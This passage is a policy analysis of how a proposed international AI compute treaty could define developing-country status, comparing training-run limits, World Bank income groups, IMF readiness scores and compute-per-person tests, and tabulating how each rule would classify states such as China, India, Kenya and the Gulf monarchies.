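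The United States has since relied on licences and deals with individual countries, while keeping its restrictions on China. The 35,000 chips that G42 may buy are equivalent to 87,500 H100s, well above the basic limit the Diffusion Rule had set for the whole UAE. Soliman describes the Gulf approvals as a blueprint that other countries in the Gulf, East Africa and South Asia could follow, and CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* suggests that the Gulf partnerships could be prototypes for later American agreements. For a country like Kenya, this approach may be worse than a published limit. Under the Diffusion Rule, Kenya could have imported tens of thousands of chips without offering anything in return, whereas in a negotiation it has much less money and energy to offer than the UAE.

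### Limits on training runs instead of countries

The main objection to all these tests is that the danger comes from individual training runs. A model trained in a poor country is as dangerous as the same model trained in a rich one, so an agreement could attach its duties to the run or the data centre and have no developing-country status.

Article IV of MIRI's draft treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the European Union presumes a systemic risk. Developers must report runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ operations before starting them, and may carry out smaller ones freely. Another rule requires every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a facility that the state has declared to an international agency, which monitors it. All parties have the same 120 days to find these clusters and move them. The agency's council can make exceptions for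 particular activities, such as medical technology or safety tests, by a two-thirds vote.

With limits this low, national compute is a poor measure of danger. A thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed pass 10²⁴ operations in about 29 days. Under the per-person test, Singapore could have almost 190,000 H100-equivalents and still count as developing. If developing-country status delayed the ban on large runs, Singapore could legally host about 190 runs of that size a month, and foreign companies would have a strong reason to rent computing capacity there.

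Outdated thresholds are also easier to update under the draft. The agency's director-general can change a threshold immediately if delay would be a security risk, and the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Governments would probably accept a quick change to a technical limit that applies to everyone more readily than one that ended their own developing status.

There is therefore a strong case for a uniform limit on training runs, but a weaker one for giving every state the same 120 days to enforce it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the clusters a government has to find may belong to universities, banks or phone companies as well as large data centres. The government needs a law that compels owners to register, customs staff who can recognise the chips, and officials who can check what owners report. Many poorer states have none of these. Lokshin finds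 that weak institutions, including unstable regulation, hold developing countries back more than electricity prices do, which suggests these states would struggle to put such measures in place in four months.

The time a state needs to inventory its clusters depends partly on how many chips and owners it has, not just on how poor it is. Kenya may have only a handful of clusters above the limit, and a visiting team from the agency could probably list them in a few weeks. India has far more chips and many more owners, so it might need years. An agreement could let the agency do the first inventory in any country that asked, which would avoid leaving some clusters uncounted during a grace period.

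Funding is harder to arrange. Under the draft, parties would finance the agency through compulsory contributions based on the United Nations scale. If the budget were $500 million and the minimum share were the UN's 0.001 per cent, a small poor state would pay $5,000 a year. It would spend far more on its own inspectors and registry, and the draft relies on voluntary contributions to fund help with building capacity. Industrialised parties to the ozone treaty, by contrast, must pay into its Multilateral Fund.

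Any such fund would need an eligibility rule even if the limits on training were the same for every country. National compute would be a poor test, because Kenya and Australia both fall below the threshold but only Kenya would need help paying its inspectors.

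## Income tests, combined tests, and how each rule sorts the same countries

A government that struggles to pay inspectors needs help whether it has few chips or many, so negotiators would probably want the eligibility rule to include income. An AI agreement could use the World Bank's income groups and give the full duties to every high-income state. On the latest figures, that rule would exclude South Korea, Singapore and all six Gulf states from developing-country status. China would still qualify, with an income per person 1 per cent below the cut-off.

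### How the World Bank measures income

The World Bank divides a country's gross national income, which is everything its residents earn in a year at home or abroad, by its population. Bank staff estimate both numbers. The Bank assigns countries to income groups on 1 July using the previous calendar year's figures, and keeps them there until the next July even if better figures arrive.

The hard step is converting local money into dollars, because a currency can lose a third of its value in a year when living standards have barely changed. The Bank's *Atlas method* averages three years of exchange rates and adjusts the two earlier ones for inflation:

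Atlas rate = (e₁ × r₁ + e₂ × r₂ + e₃) ÷ 3

Here e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the exchange rates two years ago, last year and this year. The adjustment r is the factor by which domestic prices have risen since the earlier year, divided by the same factor for international prices.

In the World Bank's example, a currency falls from 3 to 4 to 5 per dollar over three years. Domestic prices rise by half and international prices by 10 per cent. The resulting Atlas rate is 4.56 per dollar. At that rate, a national income of 150 billion in local currency, divided among 15 million people, is $2,194 per person. At the final year's market rate of 5, it is $2,000, so the choice of method changes the result by almost 10 per cent.

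The Bank can also substitute its own estimate when it considers an official exchange rate unreliable. For 2025, Turkey's income per person was $16,300 and Argentina's was $14,650, both above the high-income line, but the Bank left them in the group below because the method works poorly where high inflation persists. A treaty that used the income groups would rely on the Bank's judgement as well as its calculations.

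### The cut-offs and who falls where

Since July 2026, countries have counted as low-income with incomes up to $1,175 per person, lower-middle-income up to $4,635 and upper-middle-income up to $14,375, according to Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026). Countries above $14,375 are high-income.

The World Bank's high-income threshold dates from 1989. Until then, the Bank had identified "industrial" countries by their OECD membership and put some oil exporters in a separate group. The new threshold, $6,000 in 1987 prices, placed every country the Bank had called industrial in the high-income group, as the World Bank's *How are the income group thresholds updated?* explains. Each year the Bank adjusts the threshold for price changes in five large economies, including China and the United States.

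The table uses figures for 2025, except for Kuwait, Oman and the UAE, where they are for 2024.

| State | Income per person | Compared with the high-income line | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | $81,760 | 5.7 times | High |
| Qatar | $74,330 | 5.2 times | High |
| United Arab Emirates | $51,550 | 3.6 times | High |
| Kuwait | $41,110 | 2.9 times | High |
| South Korea | $37,880 | 2.6 times | High |
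| Saudi Arabia | $36,070 | 2.5 times | High |
| Bahrain | $28,790 | 2.0 times | High |
| Oman | $19,520 | 1.4 times | High |
| China | $14,230 | 99 per cent | Upper-middle |
| Brazil | $10,550 | 73 per cent | Upper-middle |
| India | $2,760 | 19 per cent | Lower-middle |
| Kenya | $2,200 | 15 per cent | Lower-middle |

China missed the high-income line by $145. Its income per person was above the previous year's cut-off of $13,935, but the inflation adjustment raised the line. It was also $144 short in 2021, according to figures in the South China Morning Post's *China has yet to join the ‘rich country’ club*. In Zhou and Ouyang's *High-income status seen around corner* (2026), the director of a Chinese government research department said the country would probably cross the line within one or two years. If its income per person grew by 5 per cent in dollars and the line rose by 3 per cent,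 it would cross in July 2027 with about $140 to spare.

An eligibility rule based on this line would therefore change the status of China, the world's second-largest AI power, almost as soon as the agreement took effect. A waiting period of three consecutive years, like the one donors use for aid, would delay the change until 2029 at the earliest, though little in China would have changed in the meantime. Our World in Data's *How does the World Bank classify countries by income?* points out that there are no natural breaks in income at the thresholds. Living conditions in a country just above a threshold are much like those in a country just below it.

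The line also excludes more countries as the world grows richer, because the Bank adjusts it only for inflation. A writer at the Center for Global Development, a think tank, expected countries with about the global average income to be classed as high-income by 2050. That date already looks too late, because the world average for 2025 was $14,244, only $131 below the line.

### What income gets right and what it misses

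Income per person is a reasonable guide to whether a state can build a regulator without giving up something more urgent, but it is less useful for judging whether the state can afford a fixed cost. Suppose licensing data centres and registering chips takes an agency with a budget of $20 million a year. That is about 0.016 per cent of Kenya's national income and 0.001 per cent of South Korea's. For India it is 0.0005 per cent, because India's economy is about twice the size of South Korea's even though its income per person is one-fourteenth as high. For Nauru, which is tiny but high-income, the same agency would cost 8 per cent of national income.

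Nauru would need a far smaller agency, and perhaps none at all. But the example suggests that very small rich states may need administrative help, such as a shared regional inspectorate. It also suggests that India's case for extra time rests more on its many chip owners and the other demands on its budget than on the cost of its agency.

Income is also only loosely related to AI capacity. China is in the same income group as Brazil but has somewhere between 5 and 15 per cent of the world's compute. The website Human Progress reproduces a description of China as a global leader in AI that spends a larger share of its economy on research than many European countries, although its output per hour worked is still well below theirs. Saint Kitts and Nevis is high-income but probably has almost no AI chips. Giving it the full duties would do no harm if the duties apply only to large clusters, since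 it would have nothing to report.

A fall in oil prices would move few Gulf countries below the high-income line. Kuwait's income per person fell 38 per cent, from $50,750 in 2014 to $31,660 in 2017, according to *GNI per capita, Atlas method (current US dollar prices)*, a table from ALECSO, the Arab League's education and science body. Kuwait was still far above the line. The same percentage fall today would take Saudi Arabia to about $22,500 and Bahrain to $18,000. Only Oman, at about $12,200, would drop out of the high-income group and regain the grace period.

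Countries nearer the high-income threshold have moved back and forth across it. Saudi Arabia was high-income in the late 1980s, dropped out in 1990 and did not return until 2004. Russia joined the group in 2013 (Center for Global Development, *Why $12,616?*, 2013), fell out after the oil price collapsed and returned on its 2023 figures. If an AI agreement had used this threshold with no waiting period, the fall in oil prices would have given Russia the lighter obligations.

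A country can change income group without its economy changing. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) reports that only six countries moved in the July 2026 update. Togo moved mainly because a census cut its estimated population by 11.7 per cent, which raised its income per person by 13 per cent. Jordan moved because its statisticians found that the economy was nearly 10 per cent larger than they had thought. A census like Togo's would also affect a test based on compute per person, since the same chips would be divided among fewer people.

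### Readiness indices as an alternative

If a grace period is meant to let a state build institutions, the most direct test would measure those institutions. Several organisations publish indices that try to do this for AI.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has one that covers 174 economies. IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* describes four parts, each worth a quarter of the score: digital infrastructure; human capital and labour market policies; innovation and economic integration; and regulation and ethics. For each indicator, the IMF places a country on a scale between the worst and best performers:

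score = (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

The index averages the indicators within each part and then averages the four parts. The Indian broadcaster NDTV reported scores of 0.80 for Singapore, 0.77 for the United States, 0.63 for China and 0.49 for India. A cut-off at 0.5 would make India a developing country by 0.01 and China a developed one.

The IMF's index is meant to judge how easily an economy could adopt AI, so its indicators include fixed telephone lines, postal reliability and average tariffs. None of them counts AI chips. The IMF says the index does not measure leadership in inventing AI and advises against using it for rankings. The scores also describe 2023, before companies had built most of today's largest AI data centres. Taiwan, Afghanistan, Somalia and South Sudan have no overall score because too much data is missing, though the last three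 are among the states most likely to need extra time.

The weights would cause trouble in a treaty. Each of the ten infrastructure indicators is worth about a fortieth of the total, while the regulation part lists only two indicators, each worth about an eighth. One of those two comes from a survey of opinions on how well a country's laws adapt to digital business. A gain of 8 points out of 100 on that measure alone would raise India's overall score from 0.49 to 0.50.

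A country's score can also fall because another country improved. Suppose broadband subscriptions range from 0 to 50 per 100 people and a country has 20, for a score of 0.40. If the highest figure rises to 60, that country's score drops to 0.33, although its network hasn't changed. It could then regain its grace period while being no less able to comply than before.

If a low score brought legal benefits, governments would have a reason to look unprepared. Few would cut school spending to stay under a threshold, but letting a survey go badly would be easy, and a government could also stop supplying data. At present, governments have a reason to seek a high ranking because it helps to attract investors. That incentive would limit gaming of the score, though probably not by a state that is a few hundredths above the cut-off and has a large data centre under construction.

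A readiness test could also penalise countries that act in good faith. In *Beyond the AI Divide*, Mandon (2025) predicted each country's IMF score from the sophistication of its exports and research. China, India, Ghana and Rwanda all scored higher than predicted and higher than their income groups, and regulation was among the main reasons for such results across income groups. A readiness test would therefore end the grace period sooner for a poor state that had worked on its laws than for a neighbour that had not. This is partly reasonable, because the first state needs less time, but it would be perverse to end its funding at the same moment, when it still needs money to keep its regulator running.

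The IMF uses an index of readiness for frontier technologies from UNCTAD, the UN trade body, as one of its innovation indicators. The IMF describes this indicator as reflecting the number of scientific publications and patents. A government would find these hard to hide and would not want to reduce them, so they are less open to manipulation than opinion surveys. But they are weak evidence of whether a state can inspect a data centre.

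The consulting firm Oxford Insights ranks governments on their readiness to use AI in public services. Its 2024 scores, reported by the Indonesian data site Databoks, were 84.25 out of 100 for Singapore, 79.98 for South Korea, 72.01 for China and 71.4 for Malaysia. Less than one point separated China from Malaysia, which shows that an index of government services can differ greatly from a measure of AI power. The firm redesigned the index for 2025, replacing its three main parts with six. Mandon preferred the IMF's index partly because a multilateral institution is more accountable than a private company, and treaty negotiators would surely agree.

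### Combining income with compute

An agreement could combine income and compute tests by requiring a state to be below both lines, which makes developing-country status harder to get, or below either one, which makes it easier. The table uses the high-income line for income. For compute, it uses the two thresholds worked out earlier, 31 H100-equivalents per 1,000 people and 1 per cent of the world total.

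| State | Below both (per person) | Below either (per person) | Below both (world share) | Below either (world share) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties |
| South Korea | Full duties | Developing | Full duties | Probably developing |
| Singapore | Full duties | Unclear | Full duties | Developing |
| United Arab Emirates | Full duties | Probably developing | Full duties | Developing |
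| Saudi Arabia | Full duties | Developing | Full duties | Developing |
| China | Developing | Developing | Full duties | Developing |
| India | Developing | Developing | Probably developing | Developing |
| Brazil | Developing | Developing | Probably developing | Developing |
| Kenya | Developing | Developing | Developing | Developing |

Brazil's place below the per-person compute line is inferred more from global totals than from a count of its chips. The United States and China have about 82 per cent of the world's AI compute, which leaves roughly 8 million H100-equivalents for all other countries. Brazil would need 6.6 million of those to cross the line.

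When compute is counted per person, combining the tests gives the same results for these nine states as using one test alone. The "both" column matches the income test and the "either" column matches the compute test, because none of the nine has a modest income and a lot of compute per person. Malaysia could become the first such country. Its income is $12,380 per person, and with about 35 million people it would cross the compute threshold at around 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

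Combining the income test with a test based on share of world compute moves China to the full duties under the "both" rule. China is the only state in the table that moves purely because of compute. The "either" version excludes only the United States, at least until China becomes high-income. China would then be above both lines and lose the status at once, whereas a per-person version of the same rule would let it keep the status indefinitely.

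The "both" version also gives governments less room to manipulate their status. Under "either", a rich state could keep the status by holding its compute below the threshold, for example by renting chips abroad, whereas under "both" it would also have to become poorer.

### Six rules compared

The next table adds Italy, a rich country with few known AI chips, and applies six rules:

- **List and compute.** As under the ozone treaty, a state must be on the 1989 list of developing countries and below the per-person compute threshold.
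- **OECD list.** Current OECD members take on the full duties, and the list stays fixed.
- **Self-designation.** Each state decides. "May decline" marks those that have already given up new special treatment at the WTO.
- **Income.** A state qualifies unless it is high-income.
- **Compute.** A state qualifies below 31 H100-equivalents per 1,000 people.
- **Income and share.** A state must be below the high-income line and have less than 1 per cent of world compute.

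| State | List and compute | OECD list | Self-designation | Income | Compute | Income and share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties |
| Italy | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties | Developing | Full duties |
| South Korea | Developing | Full duties | May decline | Full duties | Developing | Full duties |
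| Singapore | Unclear | Developing | May decline | Full duties | Unclear | Full duties |
| United Arab Emirates | Probably developing | Developing | Developing | Full duties | Probably developing | Full duties |
| Saudi Arabia | Developing | Developing | Developing | Full duties | Developing | Full duties |
| China | Developing | Developing | May decline | Developing | Developing | Full duties |
| India | Developing | Developing | Developing | Developing | Developing | Probably developing |
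| Brazil | Developing | Developing | May decline | Developing | Developing | Probably developing |
| Kenya | Developing | Developing | Developing | Developing | Developing | Developing |

The other four Gulf states would generally get the same classification as Saudi Arabia. Their populations are small, though, so one large data centre could put any of them over the per-person line. For Bahrain, about 50,000 H100-equivalents would be enough.

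Kenya qualifies under every rule and the United States under none. Most of the differences between the rules concern wealthy states in Asia and the Gulf. The 1989 list includes these states because they belonged to a political coalition, and the income test removes them because they are rich. South Korea and Singapore have had much the same status under the ozone, climate and trade agreements, but the OECD list would treat them differently because only South Korea joined the OECD. That list would also treat some poorer countries worse than richer ones. Colombia, an OECD member with an income of $7,900 per person, would have the full duties, while Singapore, whose income per person is ten times as high, would have extra time.

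Italy, a member of the G7, qualifies only when compute is the sole test.

### Who would object

No government has taken a position on these six rules for AI. The following is inference from each state's interests, except for references to what governments have said in other negotiations.

The United States would probably reject any rule that gave China more time, which includes the ozone-style list, the OECD list, compute per person and, for now, income. It would also reject self-designation, which it has attacked at the WTO since 2019. Of the six rules, only the combination of income and share definitely gives China the full duties. This rule resembles the 2019 American proposal, which would have disqualified members for either high income or a large share of world trade.

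China would probably reject that combination for the same reason. In 2019 it joined India, South Africa and Venezuela in arguing for measurement per person, and in March 2026 it opposed eligibility criteria imposed from outside. It might accept an income test with a long waiting period, because it would keep its developing-country status for several years after crossing the income threshold. But its decision in 2025 not to seek new benefits in trade talks suggests it may care more about being called a developing country than about any particular delay. If so, China would more readily accept a rule that let it keep the name but applied the limits than one that reclassified it.

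India has less reason to fear an income test, since its income would have to grow fivefold to reach the threshold. But a single planned data centre could push it over the threshold in a world-share test. Indian negotiators would probably object that the world-share rule punished India for having a large population to serve. Brazil could make the same complaint if its own projects went ahead.

Saudi Arabia and the UAE would lose the most from an income test. Both plan enormous data centres, and Saudi Arabia was still defending special treatment at the WTO in March 2026. Singapore would also lose its status but might not try to keep it, because it promised in 2019 not to seek special treatment in new trade talks. South Korea made a similar promise but might still resist an OECD list. Mexico almost certainly would, because it opposed the same idea in the climate talks.

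Kenya qualifies under every rule, so on paper it should prefer the strictest one, which would leave fewer countries competing for the same money. African governments did not follow that logic at the WTO in 2019, perhaps because they feared that stricter criteria would be applied to them next. The same fear, or a wish to keep the support of India and China, could lead Kenya to vote against an income test that would benefit it financially.
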